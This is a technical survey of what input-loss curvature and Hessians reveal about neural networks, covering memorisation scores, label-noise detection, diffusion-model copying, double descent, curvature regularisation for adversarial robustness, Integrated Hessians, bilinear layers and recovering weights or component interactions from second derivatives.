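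A network learns slowly along a direction with a small eigenvalue, but it can still learn unless the eigenvalue is exactly zero. In a test with random labels, ResNet18 at first struggled to fit data that varied mostly along its unfavoured directions. It succeeded with a larger training set, apparently because more data meant more training steps. When Movahedi and colleagues enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps constant, the network struggled again.

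Knowing G before training can help slightly in choosing which training images to keep. Movahedi and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 image by how strongly it lies along the directions that G weights most heavily, then removed the lowest-scoring half of the training set. ResNet18 reached 73.2% test accuracy on the remaining images, against 71.8% when they removed half at random. When they removed 90% of the images, the figures were 54.4% and 52.4%. They tested only small image datasets and networks of a few million parameters, and in the experiments on real images they removed the normalisation layers because these made G difficult to compute.

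## Curvature around data points, memorised examples and double descent

The average slope describes a network over a whole dataset, while curvature around a single training example might show how the network fits that example. Suppose an image labelled "dog" lies among images labelled "cat". To fit all these labels, the network has to raise its "dog" logit near the one image and lower it again before the neighbouring images. If the logit rises by 1 and falls back within a distance r, as in the parabola 1 − (x/r)², its second derivative has size 2/r², so halving r quadruples the curvature. An example that follows the same pattern as its neighbours needs no such bump, so high curvature at a training example would mark it as memorised.

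### Scoring training images

Testing this requires a definition of memorisation that doesn't involve curvature. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) uses one that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. If 95% of networks classify the image correctly when it is in the training set and 15% do when it isn't, the score is 0.8. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang trained thousands of networks to estimate these scores for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes.

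In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed a substitute that needs only one network. Their score is the trace of H², averaged over training, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. At each epoch (one pass through the training data), they compute the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an image's pixels. They then raise or lower every pixel at random by 0.001, on a 0-to-1 scale, compute the slope again and take the squared length of the difference. The average over ten random changes estimates the trace of H² for that epoch, up to a constant factor.

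In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), the images with the lowest scores looked typical of their class. Those with the highest scores were mislabelled digits, digits halfway between 4 and 9, unusual handbags, and pictures in the trousers class that also showed a shirt. Garg and colleagues compared their scores with Feldman and Zhang's. For networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, the cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Without weight decay, it was 0.73 and 0.66.

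Cosine similarity overstates the agreement because nearly all the numbers in both lists are positive. Two unrelated lists of exponentially distributed values have a cosine of about 0.5. The cosine rose to 0.90 on the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores, but some of that rise probably comes from selecting images with similar memorisation scores.

The test with wrong labels is more convincing. Garg and colleagues randomly changed between 1% and 10% of the labels, trained a network until it fitted them, and checked whether curvature could identify the mislabelled images. They compared curvature with "inconfidence" (one minus the network's confidence) and with Confident Learning, a method that uses cross-validation to find wrong labels. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50%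 for guessing.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Curvature | Inconfidence | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 84.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

Curvature did best when few labels were wrong, and its lead over Confident Learning had disappeared on both CIFAR datasets by 10%.

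Without weight decay, the score also picked out images that appear twice in the training set with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby" in CIFAR-100. These made up 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature in CIFAR-100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang's scores had not identified these duplicates.

### Bending or lack of confidence

The score uses the curvature of the loss, which combines the bending of the logits with a slope term that depends on the network's confidence. For two classes and a logit that is a straight line with slope 10, the slope term is 100·p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It equals 24 at p = 0.6 and 0.99 at p = 0.99, although the logit is the same straight line. Because the score adds up squared eigenvalues, it is almost 600 times larger at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.99.

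Garg and colleagues saw the effect on CIFAR-100, where the average curvature at training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell. Curvature at validation images kept rising. They reproduced the rise and fall with 30 training points in a plane, arranged in two spirals. Once the network classified every point correctly, further training pushed the logits apart and saturated the softmax but hardly moved the decision boundary.

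Averaging over epochs makes the ranking more stable, but the score still depends on the network's confidence. An image that the network stays unsure about for a hundred epochs adds a large slope term in each of them, while an image that it learns in the fifth epoch accumulates very little. The score may therefore mostly measure how long an image takes to learn.

The same reasoning probably explains the duplicates. A network gives identical images identical probabilities, so it can't be confident in both of two conflicting labels. At best it splits the probability between them, which keeps the slope term large throughout training. Without weight decay, the probabilities for the other images saturate, leaving the duplicates at the top of the list even if the logits are no more curved there than elsewhere.

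The comparison with inconfidence is a partial control, and curvature did clearly better on CIFAR-10. But confidence at the end of training would be a weak baseline, because by then a network that has memorised everything is confident about nearly every image. A fairer baseline would be measured for each image throughout training, as the curvature score is.

In later work from the same group, *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) average an image's loss over all epochs. They report that this cumulative sample loss closely resembles Feldman's score. Training already computes the loss, so the method needs no extra computation, and they estimate that it takes four orders of magnitude less than retraining networks without each image. They also claim the best results to date at finding mislabelled and duplicated images. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample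 Gradients* accumulates the slope of the loss instead, on the grounds that networks tend to learn the less memorised examples earlier.

*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) found something similar without using derivatives. To find the CIFAR-10 images whose presence in the training data an attacker can detect most easily, it ranks images by how widely their loss varied during training, measured by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Of the top 1%, 61% were among the images identified as vulnerable by an attack that requires training many networks.

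These results weaken the case that the curvature score works because it detects bending, since a score computed from the loss alone finds much the same images. Curvature might still add information, which could be tested by checking whether it predicts Feldman's score among images with the same cumulative loss.

### Theorems on memorisation and privacy

Ravikumar and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason why curvature should follow memorisation. They proved, under assumptions about the training algorithm, that

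|memorisation score| ≤ (1/L) · (expected input loss curvature of a network trained without the example) + c

where L is the largest possible loss. The proof compares the loss at an example with the loss at a slightly shifted copy. If the shifts average to zero, the slope terms cancel and the Hessian term remains.

The constant c makes the inequality trivially true for any network with an ordinary generalisation gap. One part of c is about 4m·γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ limits the gap between the training loss and the true average loss. With 50,000 examples, this part exceeds 1 unless γ is below L/200,000, and no memorisation score can exceed 1. The theorem also uses the trace of the Hessian, in which upward and downward bending cancel, whereas the experiments estimate the trace of the squared Hessian.

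In those experiments, Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks that Feldman and Zhang had released. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted each bin's average score against the highest curvature in the bin. The points lay close to a straight line, except at the extremes. To improve the fit there, they assumed that the largest loss shrinks with the square root of the number of images in a bin, so the assumed loss depends on how the images are binned. The plot supports a trend across groups of images, but it doesn't show how well curvature predicts a single image's score, because plotting only the highest curvature in each bin hides the spread.

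They also connected curvature to differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Under this guarantee, no memorisation score can exceed 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.63 for ε = 1 and above 0.9999 for ε = 10. In 240 privately trained networks, the average score of the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 images stayed well below this limit and rose with ε.

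For curvature, the corresponding limit is proportional to L(1 − e^(−ε)), plus a constant. Ravikumar and colleagues tested it for ε between 5 and 100 and report a very strong match. Over that range, 1 − e^(−ε) rises only from 0.993 to 1, so almost all of the predicted curve's shape comes from L, which they had fitted separately to the loss of the trained networks. The match therefore mainly shows that average curvature and loss change together as the privacy guarantee loosens. The slope term would produce this even if the bending of the logits did not change.

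### Diffusion models that copy their training images

The idea can be tested without a softmax in diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise from images, and they generate new images by starting from pure noise. Their loss is the squared error between the clean image and the reconstruction. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*) trained six of them on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images, one on 128 photographs of faces and one on 10,240. To measure copying, they generated 10,000 images and counted those much closer to one training image than to any other.

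Average curvature at the training images rose along with copying, but it had already started to rise before copying began. Curvature at the validation images was a better warning sign. In the face experiments, it stayed close to the curvature at training images until about the step where copying began to rise sharply, then separated from it. In the ImageNet experiments, it reached a minimum and rose again as copying became heavy, while the validation loss fell throughout and so could not be used to detect the copying. Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative gap between the two curvatures passes a threshold, which doesn't require generating any images.

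The score failed for single images. Once copying was heavy, every training face appeared among the generated images, some far more often than others, and an image's curvature didn't predict how often. The number of copies is a different quantity from Feldman's score, so this is not strictly a failed replication of the work on classifiers. Sule and colleagues propose a counterpart to Feldman's score, which measures how much more likely the model is to generate an image if it has trained on it, and show that curvature helps to bound it. But the bound uses the curvature of a model trained without the image, so computing it requires the retraining that the curvature score was meant to avoid.

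High curvature also means something different here, because the loss can curve where the network's function is flat. As a simplified case, suppose that a network has memorised an image a and returns a for every input x near it. The loss near a is then ‖x − a‖², whose Hessian is twice the identity matrix. If the network instead reconstructed every image near a perfectly, the loss and its curvature would both be zero there.

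### Curvature as networks get wider

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, 2022) studied how curvature around training images changes with network size. They trained convolutional networks at 64 different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong and no weight decay, augmentation or normalisation layers. The smallest width that could fit every training label, called the interpolation threshold, was 15. Test error followed the double-descent curve, peaking near this threshold.

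Gamba and colleagues measure the slope and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Most directions in pixel space lead to images that look like static, and they argue that a curvature estimate over all directions is noisy. They assume that natural images lie on a much lower-dimensional surface and measure curvature only along it. To find directions that stay on the surface, they slightly change an image's colours, then compare the slope at the original with the slopes at the altered copies. They also follow paths of increasingly altered copies away from each image and average the slope and curvature along them.

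The average slope and curvature both peaked at the interpolation threshold, then fell quickly as the networks grew wider. The peaks were higher around mislabelled images, but in the widest networks the loss was nearly flat even there. Gamba and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, and in ResNet18 networks with augmentation and normalisation. In networks wider than the threshold, both measures rose and fell a second time during training.

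A wide network fits a wrong label over a broad region, so at the end of long training the function need not have unusually high curvature around a memorised image. This conflicts with the idea that the function has a narrow bump around each memorised image.

Gamba and colleagues didn't separate the bending of the logits from the network's confidence. After 4,000 epochs, a wide network fits its training labels almost perfectly, which is enough to make the loss flat at those points. Two pieces of evidence don't depend on the flatness of the loss. Wider networks gave the training label to a steadily larger share of altered copies, even when that label was wrong, and measuring this share requires no derivatives. Dherin and colleagues, who used raw logits, also found that the average slope falls past the threshold. These results support the claim that wide networks vary less around their training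 data, but they don't show whether the logits bend less.

A smooth loss around the training images doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Gamba and colleagues gave wrong labels to 80% of the images in 20 CIFAR-100 classes. Wide networks again had a flat loss around both clean and mislabelled images, but the test error followed the double-descent curve only for the untouched classes. When they randomised every CIFAR-10 label, the sharpness of the loss still peaked near the threshold and then declined, though no network predicted much better than chance.

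### Training networks to bend less

If curvature makes a network fragile, reducing it should help against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool the network. The standard defence is adversarial training, which includes such inputs in the training data. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the eigenvalues of the input loss Hessian, and asked whether this reduction causes the robustness.

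Their theory approximates the loss by its slope and Hessian. Let g be the length of the loss's slope, c the rise in loss that would change the prediction, and ν the largest eigenvalue. If the slope points along that eigenvalue's direction, the shortest step that fools the network has length

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, the length is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. More curvature therefore makes the network easier to fool if the slope stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the slope and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after.

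They then penalised curvature directly with a method called CURE. It takes a small step along the sign of the loss's slope, where curvature tends to be high, and penalises the squared change in the slope. Because the step has a finite length, the method also works for ReLU networks.

Training with this penalty for 20 epochs raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 36.3% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2% with the penalty and to 79.4% with adversarial training.

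High accuracy under attack can be misleading. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that several earlier defences built on small slopes only hid the slopes that attackers use, leaving the networks easy to fool by other means. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE for this on a wider network. Its accuracy was 41.4% under the usual attack, 41.1% under longer ones and 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use slopes, so CURE doesn't seem to work by hiding them.

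But CURE changes the slope as well as the curvature, so its success doesn't show which one matters. Srinivas and colleagues separated the two on CIFAR-100. Their low-curvature networks reduce the normalised curvature (the Hessian's norm divided by the length of the slope) without penalising the slope. They compared these networks with others trained using a slope penalty, both techniques together, or the older methods. The attacks in the last column move the input a distance of 0.1.

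| Training method | Length of loss slope | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

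Cutting normalised curvature to a quarter barely improved robustness while the slope stayed steep. The slope penalty alone gave the same robustness as CURE, which had reduced the slope by the same amount. Low curvature helped more once the slope was small, and the benefit grew with the size of the attack. At an attack distance of 0.2, accuracy was 38.1% with the slope penalty alone and 42.7% with the penalty and low curvature together.

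Dividing by the slope also removes most of the effect of confidence. With two classes and probability p for the correct one, the loss's slope and its Hessian both contain the factor 1 − p, which cancels in the ratio. For the straight logit with slope 10, the normalised curvature is 9.9 at p = 0.99 and 6 at p = 0.6, while the raw slope terms were 0.99 and 24. A network is usually more confident on the images it trained on, but this has little effect on the ratio. That probably explains why the normalised curvature that Srinivas and colleagues measured was stable between training and test images, a question they left open. In their standard network it differed by only about 2.5%, while the slope and Hessian of the loss were more than ten times larger at the test images. The ratio still depends on steepness as well as bending, because a steep straight logit scores higher than a shallow one.

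Lower curvature had a clearer effect on the slopes. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to an input, the relative change in the loss's slope was about ten times smaller in low-curvature networks than in standard ones. This matters to anyone who uses slopes as explanations, because an explanation is of little use if slight noise changes it completely.

Adversarial training was still the most robust method in both studies. An epoch took about 500 seconds with adversarial training or CURE, compared with 350 for the low-curvature design combined with the slope penalty and 100 for standard training. The low-curvature design covers convolutional and fully connected layers but not self-attention, so it can't be applied without changes to the transformers behind current language models.

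## Reading features and interactions from the Hessian

The size of a Hessian leaves out most of what the matrix contains. For example, the Hessians of the product x₁x₂ and its rotated form ½(x₁² − x₂²) have the same spectral norm, trace and trace of H², although the inputs interact only in the product. Some researchers therefore read the matrix itself, treating its entries as a list of which inputs interact and its eigenvectors as the features a unit responds to.

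### Entries and eigenvectors

An exact identity supports reading the entries as interactions. Suppose someone raises input i by a and input j by b, and compares the effect of both changes together with the sum of their separate effects. The difference is

f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither) = ∫∫ H_ij, over the rectangle between the four inputs

For the product x₁x₂, the entry H₁₂ is 1 everywhere, so increasing x₁ by a and x₂ by b together raises the output by ab more than the sum of the two separate effects. If the entry Hᵢⱼ is zero everywhere, the effects of changing inputs i and j always add, and f is the sum of a function that ignores input i and another that ignores input j. The slope at a single input can't show whether two inputs interact. For example, at (1, 2), the product has the same slope as the linear function 2x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction.

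The argument for reading features from the Hessian's eigenvectors starts with a single hidden unit. If the unit computes σ(w·x), its Hessian with respect to x is σ″(w·x)wwᵀ. Wherever σ″(w·x) is nonzero, this matrix has rank one, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along the weight vector w.

Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott applied the idea to vision in 2006, using model neurons whose response is a quadratic function of the image x, ½xᵀHx + b·x + c. Slopes can describe such a neuron badly. If b is zero, the slope at a blank image is zero, although the neuron may respond strongly to an edge and equally strongly to the same edge with light and dark swapped. Berkes and Wiskott calculated which image of a fixed contrast excites the neuron most, which inhibits it most, and which changes to the most exciting image hardly affect the response. When b is zero, the most exciting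 and most inhibiting images are the eigenvectors of H with the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

### Integrated Hessians

A network's Hessian can be close to zero at the very input that someone wants to explain, because the output has levelled off there. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with this by collecting second derivatives along a path. They build on Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that divides a change in output among the inputs. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as all zeros, to the input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies each component by the distance that the input moved:

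φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These credits add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each credit is itself a function of x, so Janizek and colleagues apply the same method to it again, to find how much of input i's credit depends on input j. For two different inputs the result is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · H_ij(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The diagonal value Γ_ii is input i's credit minus its interactions with the other inputs. All the values again add up to f(x) − f(x′).

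Janizek and colleagues' main illustration is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the same outputs when the inputs are 0 or 1. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs zero credit, as it does at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Hessians assigns 0.5 to each input on its own and −0.5 to each of the two entries for the pair, so the negative interaction cancels the two positive effects. In their trained network, the output is flat around all four data points, so the ordinary Hessian at those points shows no interaction.

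The size of an interaction value is harder to interpret than its sign. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, all four values equal x₁x₂/4, so the method attributes half of the output to the inputs separately, although neither has any effect while the other is zero.

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero except where its slope jumps, so away from the jumps there is nothing to integrate. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU after training with the softplus function (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βt)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The softplus's second derivative peaks at β/4 at the bend, so the Hessian at a single point depends heavily on β. Its integral across the whole bend is always 1, so an average along a path depends less on β.

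To test Integrated Hessians against known answers, Janizek and colleagues generated data with ten random inputs and labels that were sums of 20 pairwise interactions. A network learned the labels almost perfectly. They then removed interactions from the data in the order that each method ranked them, retrained the network, and measured how fast the error grew. According to the paper's text, the error grew fastest with the Integrated Hessians ranking for all five types of interaction. According to a figure caption, the exception was an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory that takes far more computation. That estimate would have needed about 1,000 hours for 500 inputs and 1,000 examples.

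They also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small transformer that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The model rated "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated the same sentence negative and showed mostly negative interactions. In DistilBERT, several negative adjectives attached to one noun interacted positively, since each further adjective adds less to a verdict that is already negative. In a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, the method found that venetoclax and artemisinin did less together than their separate effects would suggest, and external data showed the same.

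### Bilinear layers

In a network whose output is quadratic, the Hessian is the same at every input and there is no need for a path. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks with this property. An MLP is the part of a transformer that processes each token's activations separately. Many current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input entry by entry after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer drops the activation function:

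y = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

Let u be an output direction of interest, such as the one that raises a particular logit. Hidden unit a computes (w_a·x)(v_a·x), where w_a and v_a are rows of W and V, and contributes to u with weight c_a, an entry of Pᵀu. The output along u is therefore

u·y = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_a c_a · ½(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)

The Hessian is 2Q everywhere. Writing Q in terms of its eigenvalues λ_i and unit eigenvectors e_i gives

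u·y = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)²

This describes the layer's output along u exactly and is computed from the weights without any data. Each term squares the input's overlap with one direction, so an image and its negative produce the same response. The terms don't interact, so researchers can study them one at a time and drop those with small eigenvalues.

One bilinear unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes the product x₁x₂. Its Q is [0 ½; ½ 0], and the decomposition gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², the pair of squaring units from the first section. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same Hessian. The Hessian therefore can't be used to tell whether a network has one multiplying unit or two squaring units.

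Pearce and colleagues first trained small image classifiers consisting of an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an output matrix. They decomposed Q for each class and displayed the eigenvectors as images. On MNIST, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. The two leading positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. One negative eigenvector detected an upward curve at the top right, which counts against a 5. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

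Pearce and colleagues also tried a problem with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The label depends on whether an image resembles either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. In a bilinear network trained on this task, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector was enough to solve the task. A single eigenvector fits this rule unusually well because its squared overlap with an image is the same as with the image's negative. They couldn't apply their method to the challenge's original network, which has a different architecture.

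Their adversarial masks test more directly whether the eigenvectors describe how the network uses its input. If so, adding a suitable pattern to an image should change the answer predictably. For a chosen eigenvector of the digit 3, they used only the weights to calculate a mask that activates it without activating the other leading eigenvectors. Adding this mask to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a version with its pixels shuffled, and the network misread more images as a 3. For a network trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors had patterns at the outer edge of the image, where almost no digit has any ink. A mask confined to those pixels also caused errors.

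Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs on short children's stories. Single activations in language models are usually hard to interpret, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When Q is expressed in these features, its entries show which pairs of input features raise or lower an output feature.

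They describe one circuit in detail and acknowledge that they cherry-picked it. Its output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely to come next. The largest entries of its Q combine a feature for negation with a feature that favours negative words, while the features have almost no effect on their own. The two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two inputs gives a nearly equal and opposite pair like this. The squared terms cancel when only one input is present, and the positive term dominates when both are. Predictions from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

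This low-rank structure seems to be common. Across three language models of up to 335 million weights, approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the output features. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, though the reconstruction error hardly changed. So the rank of an interaction depends partly on the autoencoder used to define the features.

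Bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly at small scale. In a six-layer model, the final loss was 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a standard gated layer, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing its activation function during further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05. The converted model is a different model, so its eigenvectors may not explain how the original worked. The Hessian is also constant only for a single layer, because attention, normalisation and the composition of several layers make the function from a transformer's input to its logits much more complicated than a quadratic.

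### Recovering weights from many Hessians

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but nothing forces a network's weight vectors to be. Consider a network with one hidden layer, where unit i applies a function g_i to its overlap with the weight vector a_i, and the output is the sum:

f(x) = Σ_i g_i(a_i·x)

Differentiating once gives the slope Σ_i g_i′(a_i·x) a_i. Differentiating again gives

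H(x) = Σ_i g_i″(a_i·x) a_i a_iᵀ

This is Singla and Feizi's formula with a single hidden layer, a weighted sum of the outer products of the weight vectors.

A single Hessian doesn't determine the weight vectors. For example, a network that sums two squaring units with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), which point at 0° and 45°, computes f = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)². Its Hessian is [4 2; 2 2], with eigenvalues of about 5.24 and 0.76 and eigenvectors at about 32° and 122°. Neither eigenvector points along a weight vector. More data wouldn't help, because the Hessian is the same at every input and many networks compute the same function. Here, f also equals 2(x₁ + ½x₂)² + ½x₂², which uses weights at about 27° and 90°.

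The situation changes if the activation function's second derivative varies. Suppose the same two units apply t³/6, whose second derivative is t. The Hessian becomes

H(x) = x₁ · [1 0; 0 0] + (x₁ + x₂) · [1 1; 1 1]

The Hessian is [2 1; 1 1] at (1, 0) and [1 1; 1 1] at (0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives [1 0; 0 0], the outer product of the first weight vector with itself. Any combination s·[1 0; 0 0] + t·[1 1; 1 1] has determinant st, so it has rank one only if s or t is zero. The only rank-one combinations of the two Hessians are therefore the outer products of each weight vector with itself, up to scale.

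Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, turned this observation into an algorithm with guarantees. Earlier work had decomposed one Hessian averaged over the data, which recovers the weights only if they are perpendicular and becomes unstable when two eigenvalues are close. Their method has four main steps:

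1. Estimate slopes at random inputs. Every slope is a combination of the weight vectors, so the slopes reveal the space in which the weights lie, and the problem shrinks from the number of inputs d to the number of hidden units m.
2. Estimate Hessians at random inputs from small differences in the network's output, and find the m-dimensional space of matrices that best contains them.
3. Find a matrix in that space with only positive eigenvalues and use it to change coordinates so that the weight vectors become almost perpendicular.
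4. Search the space for matrices with the largest possible spectral norm among those with Frobenius norm 1. The spectral norm reaches the Frobenius norm only for matrices of rank one, so the search leads to the outer products.

The guarantee requires a network with no more hidden units than inputs, linearly independent weight vectors, and activation functions with three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The slopes and the Hessians must also each vary enough across inputs to span m dimensions. The squaring network fails this condition because its Hessian is the same at every input. When the conditions hold, the method recovers each weight vector up to its sign, with an error proportional to the finite-difference step size. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the method evaluates the network 5,252 times for each sampled input.

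Later work relaxed some of these limits. In a network with two hidden layers, the Hessian gains a second group of outer products, whose vectors mix the weights of both layers and change with the input. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner, 2019) samples inputs near the origin, where these mixed vectors hardly change, so one fixed space of matrices approximately contains all the Hessians. The error bound is small when the first hidden layer is much larger than the second. The paper proves that the vectors can be recovered under conditions that can be checked afterwards, but it uses a partly heuristic rule to assign them to layers. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022) returns to a single hidden layer and allows more units than inputs,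 up to the order of the square of the number of inputs. It finds the weight directions from second-order information, then the signs by algebra and the biases by gradient descent.

These theorems are the strongest support for the view that second derivatives contain a network's features, since under their conditions the Hessians determine the weights. But they assume that the function is a shallow network of the stated form, and a large language model is far from that form.

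### Interactions between activations

The same measurements apply inside a network, because everything after a chosen layer is a function of that layer's activations. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats the search for interactions there as a problem of designing measurements. The approach starts with a list of candidate components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. An intervention changes a weighted combination of them, and the experimenter records the change in a chosen output. Each intervention then gives one equation,

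measured change = (chosen weights) · (unknown effects) + error

Each intervention gives an equation, and the equations from several interventions can be solved for the components' effects. If the unknowns include only each component's separate effect, no number of interventions will reveal a pair that acts only together, so the pairs' joint effects must be unknowns too. A Hessian-vector product can measure many pairs at once, because it gives the rate at which the output's slope with respect to every component changes as the activations move in a chosen direction.

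Erramilli tested this on an artificial system of 64 components, which has 2,080 possible terms (64 separate effects and 2,016 pairs). Only two separate effects and two pairs were nonzero. To pass, a method had to find the correct pairs in at least 99% of cases and predict the effects of new interventions with an R² of at least 0.95 (a perfect prediction has an R² of 1). One backward pass plus 12 Hessian-vector products was enough for the smaller of two intervention sizes, and 24 products for the larger. Without Hessians, 64 interventions were enough for the smaller size and 72 for the larger.

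Measuring each of the 2,016 pairs separately is a weak baseline for the Hessian-vector products. Sixty-four products, one for each component, would give the whole matrix, and the method needed three to five times fewer than that. The artificial response was also exactly quadratic, so the Hessian at the starting point predicts the effect of a step of any size. Real transformers may not be quadratic, and this test does not show how well local derivatives predict real changes in them.

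The experiments on trained language models measured the effects of finite interventions and didn't use Hessian-vector products. In GPT-2 small, Erramilli studied a task in which Alice and Bob go to a shop, Alice gives a book to someone, and the model should name Bob. Earlier researchers had identified the groups of attention heads involved. Removing the three primary heads lowered Bob's lead over Alice by 0.46 logits, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.35. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.87, about 1.06 more than the sum. This excess is the mixed difference from the identity above, with its sign reversed because it measures a decrease in the lead. It agrees with the earlier finding that the backup heads matter most when the primary heads have been removed.

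A larger interaction involved two heads that suppress names earlier heads have begun to copy. Removing those two alone raised Bob's lead by 2.27 logits on average, but removing them together with the primary heads raised it by only 0.14. With the primary heads gone, there is little evidence for Bob left to suppress. Adding a single product term for this pair of groups raised the R² on new interventions from 0.75 to 0.89. A three-way interaction of 0.3 to 0.6 logits remained, which a Hessian can't capture because it contains only pairwise interactions.

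In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger language model, interactions instead added little predictive accuracy. Erramilli pushed the activations along one direction at each of eight layers and measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing a request. The separate effects of the eight pushes predicted the results of new interventions with an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairwise products raised the R² to 0.984 and did not reduce the average error. How much interactions matter therefore depends on which components and outputs one measures.

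### Cost, coordinates and causal tests

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In the bilinear story model, the autoencoder's dictionary had 2,048 features, which gives about 2.1 million possible pairs for each output feature, too many to read one by one. The methods above all assume some structure that makes the matrix smaller, such as a few large eigenvalues, a few interacting pairs or a small number of hidden units. Pearce and colleagues found evidence of a few large eigenvalues in their models. Erramilli's artificial system had few interacting pairs by construction, so success on it doesn't show that interacting pairs are rare in trained networks.

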